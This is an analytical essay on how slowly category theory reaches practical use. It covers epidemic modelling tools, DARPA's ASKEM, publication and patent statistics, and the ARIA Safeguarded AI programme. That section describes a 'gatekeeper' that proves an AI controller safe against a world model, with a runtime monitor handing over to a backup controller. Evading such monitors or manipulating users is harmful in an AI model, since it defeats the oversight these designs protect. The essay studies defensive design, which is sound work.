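Advocates say that category theory prevents mistakes, so mistakes are particularly worth counting. Many stock-and-flow programs already check units, as Baez and his colleagues noted in 2022. But Baez later told Quanta Magazine that when someone types "35" into conventional software, the program can't determine whether it means dollars, people or doses. In 2025, Li and colleagues still listed units among the future extensions of their own framework.

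A malaria example from Libkind and colleagues contains an error that their modelling software did not catch. They joined models of infection in people, infection in mosquitoes, and mosquito bites, then swapped in three versions of the bite model. In the simplest version the infection died out, so they concluded that it didn't fit real malaria. However, its two transmission rates were roughly 1,000 and 2,000 times too low compared with the other versions. They had divided both rates by the number of people but had not multiplied by the number of people or mosquitoes still uninfected. With corrected rates, the infection grows without limit, which is also unrealistic, so they were right to reject this version. The software joined the parts correctly but did not detect the wrong rates, which a check of units could have caught.

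Their test on real data was also inconclusive. They fitted the five-state model to five months of COVID-19 infections in the US state of Georgia, and their estimate of the starting population was wrong by about a factor of ten. They presented this as the kind of mismatch that should prompt a modeller to revise one part of the model, which their software would make easier, but they did not make the revision themselves.

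### From ASKEM to everyday use

DARPA gave these ideas a larger trial. Its *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling* describes ordinary modelling as manual, slow and prone to error. The programme of the same name, ASKEM, was to run for 42 months and cover epidemics and space weather. DARPA chose the Topos Institute, the University of Florida and the University of Colorado Denver to work on composing and comparing models (DARPA, 2022). Harvard Medical School received a separate contract for the same part of the programme.

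Splitting a model by age was one of the programme's test problems. *Evaluation Scenario 1*, a solution to a January 2023 task, examines how a population's age distribution affects an epidemic. The programme's main software, Terarium, also lets users split a model by location or demographics. DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, which describes Terarium, doesn't mention category theory or AlgebraicJulia. Two groups were working on composition, so the feature doesn't prove that the categorical method reached users.

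*Toward a comprehensive system for constructing compartmental epidemic models* (2023), by other researchers, cites both AlgebraicPetri and the paper by Libkind and colleagues, but a citation doesn't show that they used the package. Quanta Magazine reported in March 2026 that StockFlow had not yet spread among epidemiologists. Nathaniel Osgood, the computer scientist who worked on Saskatchewan's pandemic response and helped to create StockFlow, teaches it to his students. They count as users other than its creators, but they use it because their teacher assigned it. StockFlow therefore doesn't yet clearly pass the test for a working tool.

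Part of the reason may be that the software wasn't ready. In 2022 users had to write Julia code. The developers were still building a graphical interface and planned to expand training once it was good enough. By 2025 they had ModelCollab, which lets several people edit a diagram in a web browser, and the Topos Institute was developing CatColab. The potential audience is also limited. Baez and colleagues describe health modellers who use stock-and-flow diagrams as a minority, since most mathematical epidemiologists work directly with equations.

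### Climate models and the cost of switching

Climate scientists have an even greater need to combine models, because they must join the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. But Baez and others told Quanta that category theorists have no influence in the field, partly because existing climate models work well enough even though their parts fit together loosely. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist at Tallinn University of Technology, said that when his colleagues offer to rebuild a model from first principles, scientists ask how long it will take. He called such a rebuild "a big investment before you can reap the benefits".

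His explanation is believable. A climate model can have more than a million lines of code, and scientists have spent decades checking the leading models against observations. They would have to repeat much of this checking before they trusted a new version. But the article gives only the category theorists' account and quotes no climate scientists.

Climate scientists do rewrite models from scratch when they expect enough in return. In 2018 a group led by the California Institute of Technology began writing a new climate model in Julia, the language Catlab uses, so that the model could learn from observations and run on modern hardware. The US Department of Energy rewrote its atmosphere model to run on graphics processors. Since the 1990s, climate scientists have also used programs called couplers to pass heat, water and momentum between separate models, so they already have a practical form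 of the composition that category theorists offer. More rigour might make these connections safer or easier to change, but nobody has shown by how much.

The effort of switching software is a weaker explanation in epidemiology. Retyping nine equations is quick, although learning Julia and testing the new version take longer. Epidemiologists have also taken up new software quickly. Covasim, a simulator built in 2020, informed decisions in more than a dozen countries within about a year. *MEmilio* (2026), which presents another simulator, lists public code for Covasim, EpiModel and at least six other epidemic packages. Covasim came with a ready-to-run COVID-19 model, so its users benefited almost at once. StockFlow users first have to build or translate a model, and they benefit later, when they want to change it or join it to someone else's.

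That delay supports part of Hadzihasanovic's argument, since even a modest effort to switch can put people off if the benefit comes much later. But if that effort were the main obstacle, StockFlow should do well among people who have nothing to switch from, such as students and teams modelling a new disease. A good test would be how many of Osgood's students keep using it when they can choose their own software. For now, the more likely explanation in epidemiology is that the benefit is small for most models, or at least that nobody has given epidemiologists a reason to think otherwise.

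AI may soon make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Terarium's assistants can already extract models from scientific papers and write code to change them, and better assistants should make it much easier to translate an old model into a new framework. If the effort of switching is why epidemiologists and climate scientists haven't adopted the categorical tools, they should then start to do so.

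## Publication records and the time from theory to use

Publication records cover the whole field, unlike case reports on single projects, and they show that most category theorists write for other mathematicians. Patents and the dates of individual tools suggest that practical results, when there are any, take roughly a decade.

### Eighty years of papers

The broadest survey is *Mapping Category Theory*, which Eugenio Llanos and three colleagues released in November 2026. One of them, Valeria de Paiva, works at the Topos Institute, so the survey was partly written from inside the field. The team searched zbMATH Open, a database in which experts assign subject codes to mathematical publications, for everything from 1942 to 2024 that had category theory as a main or secondary subject. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 30,854 publications by 13,392 authors, though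 some of their counts use the original 33,947 publications.

Category theory has grown faster than mathematics as a whole for the last fifteen years. It produced about 500 papers a year in the 1970s, slowed in the 1980s, and has produced more than 800 a year over the past decade. More than 1,500 people now publish on it each year, compared with a few dozen before 1960, although about half of all authors appear only once. The subject matter has also widened. The ten most common subject codes accounted for about 45 per cent of publications in the 1950s, but 15 to 20 per cent in recent decades.

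Little of this work is applied. About 14 per cent of the publications have only category theory codes, and another 73 per cent combine them with other pure mathematics. The remaining 13 per cent, or 4,287 publications, have at least one applied code:

| Applied field | Publications |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 2,701 |
| Physics | 1,378 |
| Systems theory and control | 139 |
| Game theory and economics | 127 |
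| Information and communication | 103 |
| Biology | 59 |

Most of the computer science is theoretical. Codes for the theory of computing appear alongside category theory codes 3,962 times, and codes for artificial intelligence only 204 times. These figures count pairs of codes, so one paper can contribute several. Quantum theory comes second. Researchers in computing mostly use the general theory of categories and the branch that includes monads, while those in quantum theory use monoidal categories and homological algebra, a set of algebraic methods that grew out of topology. The software record is similar, with monads used in programming languages and string diagrams in quantum compilers.

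Llanos and colleagues also examined which subjects category theorists cite. In papers with only category theory codes, 51 per cent of the cited topics belong to category theory. Most of the rest are in algebra, topology and logic, while quantum theory accounts for 1.4 per cent and computer science for 1.3 per cent. The team concludes that the core of category theory keeps absorbing ideas from neighbouring fields and making them more abstract. Baez and Fong predicted in 2015 that ideas would at first flow from engineering into mathematics, but these figures suggest that even this flow is small. The figures don't measure the flow from mathematics into engineering, which would require counting how often engineers cite category theory.

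The survey's main gap is work published outside mathematics. zbMATH covers computer science and physics only in part, and the applied papers it does include may lack the category theory code. For example, the survey counts only 59 publications in biology, although biologists have used UMAP in a great many studies. Their papers are about cells, so nobody would give them a category theory code.

### From paper to patent

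Patents record a kind of use that publication counts don't measure. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected nearly 5 million American patents to 32 million scientific papers. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on. Among papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent had some link to a later patent. Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other science in the study, but mathematics had substantial indirect links.

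Direct links took about six years on average, and indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries yield benefits in "a couple of decades". That estimate is probably too optimistic for mathematics, because a citation chain can be long and a passing mention is enough to extend it.

Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, studied 117,590 papers from six fields. Mathematics again came last, behind genetics, pharmacology, engineering, biochemistry and physics. The ranking is supposed to show how likely a patent is to cite a paper from each field. But the sample contained only papers that at least one patent had cited, so the ranking can't show how many papers in each field no patent cites.

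Other estimates of the delay range from under four years to almost fourteen, largely because they measure different things:

- Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports on 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had cited 40 per cent of them. The average leaves out the other projects, some of which may still get a first citation after a much longer wait.
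- *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) gives an average of 10.5 years for research on how people use computers. This is the age of all the papers that patents cited, not the wait for a first citation, and it has been rising.
- *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 physics papers that other scientists had ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. Patents cited 62 of them, after an average of 13.7 years.

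Of these papers, 16 per cent reached a patent, compared with about 4 per cent of all papers. This last result may encourage category theorists, but it does not measure the prospects of neglected work in general, because the group includes only papers that scientists eventually noticed.

Patents are a poor measure of category theory's practical use. Most countries don't allow patents on mathematics as such, and Haskell's main compiler, OCaml, Augeas, PyZX and StockFlow are all open source. Even a direct citation in a patent can be weak evidence of use. Dorta-González and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which only 24 per cent of the academic papers listed on patents' front pages also appeared in the main text.

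### Lags in eight cases

The dates when software appeared are more informative. A theory's lag is the time from its first statement to the first working tool based on it. The table gives this lag, as of December 2026, for eight of the cases in earlier sections, along with a date for some of the older mathematics behind each theory.

| Case | Older mathematics | Founding theory | First implementation | First outside use | Lag in years |
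|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monads in Haskell | 1958 | 1988 | 1992 | 1995 | 7 |
| Lenses | 1982 | 2005 | 2005 | 2008 | 3 |
| Algebraic effects | 1963 | 2001 | 2010 | 2022 | 21 |
| ZX-calculus | 1991 | 2008 | about 2010 | 2019 | 11 |
| Specware at Boeing | 1958 | 1977 | 1995 | 1997 | 20 |
| Categorical databases | 1958 | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 | 5 |
| StockFlow | 1967 | 2015 | 2022 | none yet | 11 so far |
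| String diagrams of MDPs | 1996 | 2023 | 2023 | none yet | 3 so far |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. The Haskell standard that included monadic input and output came out in May 1996, according to the timeline in Peyton Jones's *Wearing the hair shirt*. The table uses 1995, when Gordon and Hammond's *Monadic I/O in Haskell 1.3* described the feature as already available in many Haskell systems. For algebraic effects, the table uses the release of OCaml 5.0, although some smaller projects adopted handlers earlier.

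The dates for Specware and databases may be earlier than their first practical use. Boeing's engineers generated their first component in 1997, but there is no sign that the work reached production. In the discussion that Downes started, Wisnesky says he began working with the database theory's author around 2011 and that their company, Conexus, left MIT in 2015. The date when Conexus got its first customer doesn't seem to be public.

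The six finished cases have a median lag of 9 years and a range of 3 to 21. The choice of starting date changes these figures a great deal:

| Counting from | Range of the six finished cases | Median of the six | Median of all eight if the other two never find users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mathematics | 26 to 59 years | 38 years | 48 years |
| Founding theory | 3 to 21 years | 9 years | 15.5 years |
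| First implementation | 2 to 12 years | 3 years | 6 years |

An advocate can therefore say that categorical software finds users in about three years, and a sceptic can use the same cases to say that it takes four decades. The founding theory is the fairest starting point for someone deciding whether to fund research, because the older mathematics already exists and nobody knows at the start whether there will be an implementation.

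Leaving out StockFlow and the MDP software makes the record look better than it is. If both found outside users today, the median time from founding theory to outside use would still be 9 years, but if neither ever did, it would rise to 15.5. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case only for the years observed so far. Here it gives a median of 11 years.

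Even that figure is probably too low, because people remember the theories that led to software. Robert Rosen's categorical biology dates from the 1950s and has produced no comparable tool. If we add it to the table as a ninth case and assume that none of the three unfinished cases ever comes into use, the median rises from 15.5 to 20 years. A stricter definition of use has a similar effect. If the Boeing and database cases also count as unfinished, half of the original eight theories have no established outside use.

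### Why practitioners say it takes so long

Jules Hedges, who works on a categorical theory of games, has argued that turning a finished theory into a working application is at least as hard as developing the theory and needs almost completely different skills. Each real problem has its own details that don't fit the theory. Hedges thinks researchers have to accept the limits of categorical methods and then carry on with other methods.

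Wisnesky's early database software, for example, replaced people's names with numbers. In the thread that Downes started, Wisnesky says that David Spivak, who developed the theory, "had no way of knowing" this would be a problem. Nobody noticed it until someone had to move real data.

Few engineers can learn the category theory they need from books. In the same thread, Baez described people who had read introductions to category theory hoping to apply it to their own work and found that it wasn't so easy. Most scientists don't know a category theorist, but Kevin Carlson, another participant, thought they would probably still have to collaborate with one to make serious use of the theory.

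Textbook examples can also put specialists off. Downes objected to a well-known introduction that treats chemistry as a monoidal category without further caveats. Lithium aluminium hydride is useful in dry solvents but explodes in water, so a chemist has to control which substances meet. Other participants weren't convinced that this breaks any categorical law. But Downes also argued that many scientists will dismiss a whole resource after finding what looks like a basic mistake about their own field.

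Career incentives widen the gap. Fabrizio Genovese has described a period of months or years in which a project is too practical for category theorists and not yet useful enough for anybody else. AI specialists, for example, aren't interested in a new way of describing a problem until it leads to a method that outperforms existing ones on standard tests.

The ZX-calculus shows how a field can get out of this position. John van de Wetering, who helped write PyZX, recalls that the necessary theory existed long before anyone tried hard to get new practical results from it. He also thinks the calculus succeeded because its users can ignore the category theory.

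These explanations fit the shortest lags in the table. The people who developed lenses built a programming language for them at the same time, and Wadler put monads into a form that programmers could use without learning category theory. But practitioners have an obvious reason to blame missing skills and poor incentives, since the other possibility is that their theory doesn't help much. StockFlow doesn't fit the explanations as well. It still hasn't spread, even though its team has the combination Baez recommends, with category theorists, programmers and people who worked on a government's pandemic response.

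### What AI can speed up

By late 2026, AI agents could often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems had also proved famous conjectures in a form that a computer can check line by line. Both abilities should speed up some of the steps from theory to use.

The first implementation is the easiest part to speed up. In the eight cases, it came a median of 3.5 years after the founding theory, but not all of that time was spent on programming. Specware appeared 18 years after its founding theory, but Joseph Goguen and others built related specification languages in the meantime. Implementing algebraic effects depended on Plotkin and Pretnar's 2009 account of error recovery, and the language Eff followed within about a year.

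Faster coding with AI could have cut the median lag of the six finished cases from 9 years to 6. This rough estimate assumes that AI would have removed the whole delay before the first implementation of monads, lenses, the ZX-calculus and categorical databases, and made no difference to Specware and algebraic effects. Most of the saving depends on users arriving just as quickly after an earlier release. The estimate also puts the release of monads in 1988, which wasn't possible because the first version of Haskell dates from 1990, according to Peyton Jones.

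AI could make an even larger difference to proofs. Boeing's engineers did many of their proofs by hand, and the seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on a small kernel. An AI system can now attempt such proofs and submit them to a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, which rejects any invalid step. The engineers have to trust only the checker and the statement of what it has checked, not the AI.

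That statement can still be wrong. In the NSA's trial of door-entry software, the Specware team misread a requirement, and a better prover would only have verified the wrong program sooner. AI may help here too, for example by listing ambiguities in the requirements and asking the customer about each one, but the answers must come from someone who knows what the building's doors are supposed to do.

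Adoption is the hardest part to speed up, and in some cases the longest. It took 12 years to go from Eff to OCaml 5.0, and about nine from the first ZX software to PyZX's first outside users. Some of this was engineering that AI could have accelerated, such as rewriting OCaml's runtime software. The rest depended on people deciding that learning something new was worth the effort. StockFlow has been available since 2022, so a lack of code no longer explains why so few epidemiologists use it.

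AI might also supply the combination of skills that practitioners say they lack. An assistant with knowledge of both epidemiology and category theory could explain a categorical model in terms an epidemiologist uses and flag when a mathematically correct answer is useless. Baez needed ten years and several collaborators to combine that knowledge. This is a reasonable hope, but there doesn't seem to be a documented case of AI bringing a categorical tool to users who would otherwise have ignored it.

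The same assistants also improve the alternatives. Proofs that take less work help engineers who use the B-Method or ordinary refinement as much as those who use Specware. An epidemiologist who can ask an AI system to add ten age groups to an existing model and test the result has less reason to learn StockFlow.

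## The Safeguarded AI programme as an investment in category theory

In February 2025 Baez described Safeguarded AI as the most important programme linking AI and category theory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, started it in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million and plans to end it in late 2027. Only part of that money pays for category theory, and ARIA has cancelled much of the work that the theory was supposed to support.

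### The 2024 plan for a gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted guarantees that testing can't provide. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, pointed out that testers can try only a finite set of prompts on an AI model, while its users will try many others. The thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within limits that a computer had proved safe. For a system that balances an electricity grid, the plan would work roughly like this:

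1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including demand, weather and faults.
2. They write a safety specification. It might set an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. They train an AI controller to run the grid.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
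5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If the safety check fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

This is a version of "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in a 2024 paper. Their proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The strongest verifiers prove that the risk stays below a threshold. Dalrymple was also willing to fund weaker ones, including estimates whose accuracy is guaranteed only as computing time grows without limit, if a search for worst cases accompanied them.

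All such guarantees depend on the world model. If the engineers leave a type of fault out of the model, the proof doesn't cover it. Dalrymple therefore looked for early applications in which scientists already understand the system and small measurement errors don't ruin predictions. Electricity grids and supply chains may qualify, but many of the feared harms from advanced AI involve systems that don't. For example, nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how an AI system might manipulate its users.

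Dalrymple also wanted rival powers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In a simple game-theoretic model, they would agree if the approach was ready in less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The programme used category theory because a realistic world model mixes several kinds of mathematics. A model of an electricity grid, for example, has to represent continuous currents, switches that are on or off, and random weather. Dalrymple also wanted to connect models from different fields, since events in one can affect another, as when a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. The theorists had to find a common framework for differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other modelling languages.

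### Who got the theory money

In August 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects. Judging by their titles and descriptions, half are mainly about category theory:

| Main method | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 8 | 3 |
| Other mathematics and computer science | 7 | 4 |

The boundary is fuzzy, and a closed project may simply have reached the end of its grant. In one categorical project, Sam Staton's group at Oxford studies ways to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour. In another, Amar Hadzihasanovic is developing Petri nets for systems that switch between modes of operation. ARIA wants the theorists to jointly produce a single dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications, controllers and proofs.

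Most of the programme's £59 million budget was never meant for category theory. The original plan set aside £18 million for one machine learning team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its user interfaces. Together, these two items make up more than half of the budget.

### Two tanks and a double category

The project closest to the programme's original aims is double categorical systems theory, led by David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK, the British branch of the Topos Institute. Engineers connect models to other models and also replace them with simpler ones. An ordinary category has one kind of arrow, which is enough for only one of these activities, so the theory uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow and squares that show when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. In *Towards a double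 operadic theory of systems* (2025), Sophie Libkind and Myers use one kind for interactions between systems and the other for maps from one system to another.

Two water tanks are enough to show the idea. The upper tank holds x litres and drains at x litres a minute into the lower tank. The lower tank holds y litres and drains twice as fast for its contents, at 2y litres a minute. If water enters the upper tank at a litres a minute, the levels change at these rates:

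- Upper tank: a − x
- Lower tank: x − 2y

Each tank's interface is its inflow and outflow, and the interaction makes the upper tank's outflow the lower tank's inflow. With a steady 6 litres a minute flowing into the upper tank, it settles at 6 litres and the lower tank settles at 3.

Suppose the upper tank is two small tanks side by side, which drain at the same rate relative to their contents. Adding their contents together gives one tank that follows the equation above, so there is a map from the detailed model to the simple one. An engineer can merge the small tanks and then attach the lower tank, or attach the lower tank first and then merge the small ones. Both orders give the same result, and a square in the double category represents this.

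The map doesn't exist if one small tank drains at 1 litre a minute for each litre in it and the other drains twice as fast per litre. A total of 4 litres could then produce any outflow from 4 to 8 litres a minute, depending on where the water is. The simple model keeps only the total, so it can't determine the flow into the lower tank.

Myers (2020) proved in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* that steady states, trajectories and repeating cycles combine by the rules of matrix multiplication. Suppose a more complicated upper component has two steady states with a low outflow and one with a high outflow. The lower component has one steady state if its inflow is low and three if it is high. When the upper component flows into the lower one, the combined system has 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 steady states.

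Maps to simpler models matter for safety because nobody is likely to verify a complete model of a national grid. Engineers will prove things about a simplified model, and they need to know when the proof also applies to the detailed one.

### Composing Lyapunov functions

At a workshop before the programme began, participants asked whether one could build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs for its parts. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026), who both hold ARIA grants, answer yes for certain properties.

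They start from contracts like those in HACMS, each with an assumption and a guarantee. They noticed that a contract has the same shape as the component itself. A component has one function that updates its state and another that produces its output, and its contract has one condition for each function. Both are lenses, the structure behind Augeas. This gives two rules:

- If every component satisfies its contract and the contracts fit the wiring, the whole system satisfies its own contract.
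- If a simple model satisfies a contract and a detailed model maps onto it, the detailed model satisfies the translated contract.

These rules cover yes-or-no properties, such as whether a tank ever overflows. For stability, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions, which control engineers have relied on for decades. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero only at equilibrium. If the number keeps falling when nothing disturbs the system, the system returns to equilibrium, so engineers can show that it is stable without solving its equations.

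In the tanks, let x, y and a now stand for the differences from the normal values of 6 litres, 3 litres and 6 litres a minute. The equations stay the same. The squares x² and y² work as Lyapunov functions, and a little algebra shows that:

- x² changes at a rate of at most a² − x²
- y² changes at a rate of at most x²/2 − 2y²

The lower tank's stability depends on x, which acts on it as a disturbance. But the upper tank lowers its own number at a rate of x², and the disturbance it passes on raises the lower tank's number at only half that rate. Adding the two lines shows that V = x² + y² changes at a rate of at most a² − V/2, so the connected tanks are stable too. Capucci and Myers call the amount of damping that a connection uses up the connection's "slack". They prove that slacks add up as more parts are connected, and that the whole system is stable as long as enough of the original damping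 remains.

If the inflow never differs from normal by more than 1 litre a minute, V eventually falls to about 2, which puts each level within about 1.4 litres of normal. The true limits are 1 litre for the upper tank and half a litre for the lower one. The composed guarantee is therefore correct but loose, and a long chain of components could make it looser.

Eduardo Sontag, who introduced this notion of stability in 1989, had already established this result for systems connected in a row, as Capucci and Myers acknowledge. Since the 1990s, control engineers have also had "small-gain" theorems for systems connected in loops. The paper's contribution is to treat stability, yes-or-no safety properties and several kinds of machine in much the same way. But the stability case didn't fit its general construction, so Capucci and Myers had to build it separately. They leave software to future work,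 and someone must still find the contracts and Lyapunov functions.

### CatColab

The most usable categorical software connected with the programme is CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling environment. ARIA's current thesis lists it among work that motivates or extends the programme. In *CatColab*, Patterson (2024) announced it as a way for people with no training in category theory to use modelling languages based on the theory. A user chooses a "logic", such as database schemas or biochemical networks, and builds a model in a web browser.

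Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (June 2026) let users join stock-and-flow diagrams by sharing stocks, which StockFlow could already do in 2022. With v0.6, users could join models by shared variables in every logic that CatColab offers.

CatColab's developers have also found a limit to their original approach, which treated every model as a categorical structure. This works for a database schema, where composing two arrows means following one link and then another, but less well for a stock-and-flow diagram, because infection followed by recovery isn't itself a flow. Patterson (2026) wrote in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* that many scientific models "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small" and proposed supporting models made of plain sets. Double categories would still describe the modelling languages, but many individual models would no longer be categories.

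Work since June has continued in the same direction. In July, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presented a way to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a program for simulating physical systems such as fluids. The Topos Institute published two posts on formal modelling with help from large language models in September and October, and one on a type theory for double-categorical languages. There seem to be no public figures on how many people outside the institute use CatColab for their own work.

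### From electricity grids to cybersecurity

While the theorists worked, ARIA changed the rest of the programme. It first cancelled the £18 million machine learning award. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* would have had the winning team work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably soon arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, the agency did, and it moved the money to tooling, which includes the mathematical theory.

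ARIA next cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems such as grids, but let the first-phase projects finish. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had hoped to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI while the riskiest models might still be kept from the public, but AI had advanced faster than it expected and that hope had proved wrong. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since it began, took over as director. ARIA said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

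In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids and water systems. Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

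The new thesis still relies on category theory. Ammann writes that "our bet on what makes this achievable is categorical and diagrammatic foundations". The argument is that program syntax trees, Petri nets, electronic circuits and string diagrams are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one framework can represent them all. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this idea to Codd's relational model and SQL. The coSQL researchers made the same comparison for their own standard, which was unsuccessful.

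A single framework can be possible without being useful, and the turn to cybersecurity weakens the case for one. A common language is most valuable when a model mixes electric currents, weather and human behaviour. A firewall is mostly code, and programmers can already verify code with Rocq, Lean and Iris. The case would grow stronger again if the programme reached its later targets, which include medical devices and industrial control systems. Ammann doesn't say how much of the £18 million will go to category theory, and the tooling plans also cover databases, version control and fast proof checkers.

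### Work that uses ordinary formal methods

Several parts of the programme don't depend on category theory. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham and Alessandro Abate at Oxford lead projects on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Giacobbe's project studies supermartingales, quantities that never rise on average. For a system with random behaviour, they serve much the same purpose as Lyapunov functions. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their rules to these certificates, which would let engineers combine certificates for separate parts of a system.

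ARIA features the supply-chain project, SAILS, more prominently than any other application. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead it. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and chose the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. In its account of SAILS, ARIA doesn't mention category theory or report any savings or a system in daily use.

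| Work | Main mathematics | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab | Category theory, with plain sets proposed for some models | Version 0.6 released in June |
| Composing Lyapunov functions | Category theory and control theory | Proofs, but no software |
| Supermartingale certificates | Probability theory | Research continuing |
| SAILS | Supply-chain models | Interviews, models and industrial partners |
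| Verified security software | Machine-checked proofs | First teams not yet announced |

### What the programme can show by the end of 2027

The 2024 plan set two demanding tests: a trained controller with a proven safety bound had to outperform uncertified controllers in simulation, and an organisation had to use a gatekeeper in real operations. ARIA has cancelled the funding rounds for both. Ammann defines success more loosely, as "credible proof points" on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible.

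The first evidence that the programme works will probably come from cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on 3 December 2026, the agency would announce the teams from its first cybersecurity call in the coming months and was accepting new proposals. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, only about six of which fit into 2027, and a separate group will attack each system they verify. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so a small verified component, such as a firewall, seems achievable by the end of 2027. The programme would clearly fail its own narrower test if no verified system survived the attacks, or if none reached a real user.

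A verified firewall wouldn't show that category theory had helped, however, because a team could succeed with Lean alone. ARIA's description of a strong team mentions security, formal methods and AI-assisted work, but not category theory. To test whether category theory helps, ARIA could ask two teams to verify the same system of hardware and software, such as a water pump and its control program. Both teams would have the same AI agents and computing budget, but only one would use the categorical toolkit. ARIA could then replace the pump and compare how much work each team needed to repair its proof. The toolkit should help most with this repair, because its main promised benefit is the reuse of proofs about unchanged parts.

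Without such a test, the best evidence would be security teams or outside engineers choosing the toolkit when they had alternatives. If the theorists finish their reference definition of the modelling languages, that would show only that the theory is complete. If the verified systems work but nobody used the categorical tools to build them, the investment in category theory will not have helped the programme that paid for it. Ammann expects the most important applications to appear after 2027, which is reasonable for basic infrastructure. Myers published the core of double categorical systems theory in 2020, and the six categorical theories that found outside users took a median of nine years to do so, so a lack of users by the end of 2027 wouldn't yet be unusual.

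## Results of category theory in agent foundations

The Safeguarded AI programme needs mathematical models of things that engineers already understand fairly well, such as power grids and firewalls. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand the AI itself in the same way, so they look for exact definitions of goals, beliefs and agency that would let them prove what advanced AI systems will and won't do. Several groups have tried to build such definitions with category theory. They have proved correct theorems and drawn some useful distinctions, but they could have stated most of what they learned about agents without it. Nobody seems to have used category theory to discover anything about a working AI system.

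### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published them online in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented the core of the theory to philosophers. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each act, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting outcome in each cell.

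In one of their examples, an agent decides whether to ask for chocolate. The numbers measure how much the agent enjoys the resulting snack:

| | Only fruit available | Fruit and chocolate available |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The original table has four columns, because the fruit may be an apple or an orange. The agent likes both equally, so replacing each snack with how much the agent enjoys it makes some columns identical, and merging the duplicates leaves the table above. This replacement is a functor. An arrow from one frame to another maps the first frame's acts to acts in the second, and the second frame's environment states to states in the first, so that the outcomes match. Mathematicians have studied these tables and arrows since the 1970s under the name Chu spaces.

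The theory's main subject is subagents. Suppose a company sells in two countries and can set a high, medium or low price in each, which gives it nine acts. If it promises never to charge the low price, it has four acts left. The company bound by this promise is an "additive" subagent of the original company, with fewer acts and the same environment. The manager for one country, who now chooses between high and medium, is a "multiplicative" subagent of the company that made the promise. The other manager's choice becomes part of this manager's environment.

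In general, C is a subagent of D if C's choice and somebody else's together determine what D does. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every subagent arises as in the example, by making a commitment and then dividing a team. The proof is short. D can commit to avoiding any acts that the two choices never produce together. The remaining acts are exactly those that the two choices do produce.

The theorem separates two ideas that people easily confuse, a person bound by an earlier promise and a member of a group. The theorem doesn't need category theory. Garrabrant and colleagues define a subagent both categorically and, equivalently, with ordinary functions, and they prove the theorem from the second definition. They put the categorical details in an appendix and left a full categorical foundation for later. But the arrows came from Chu spaces, so category theory probably guided the work.

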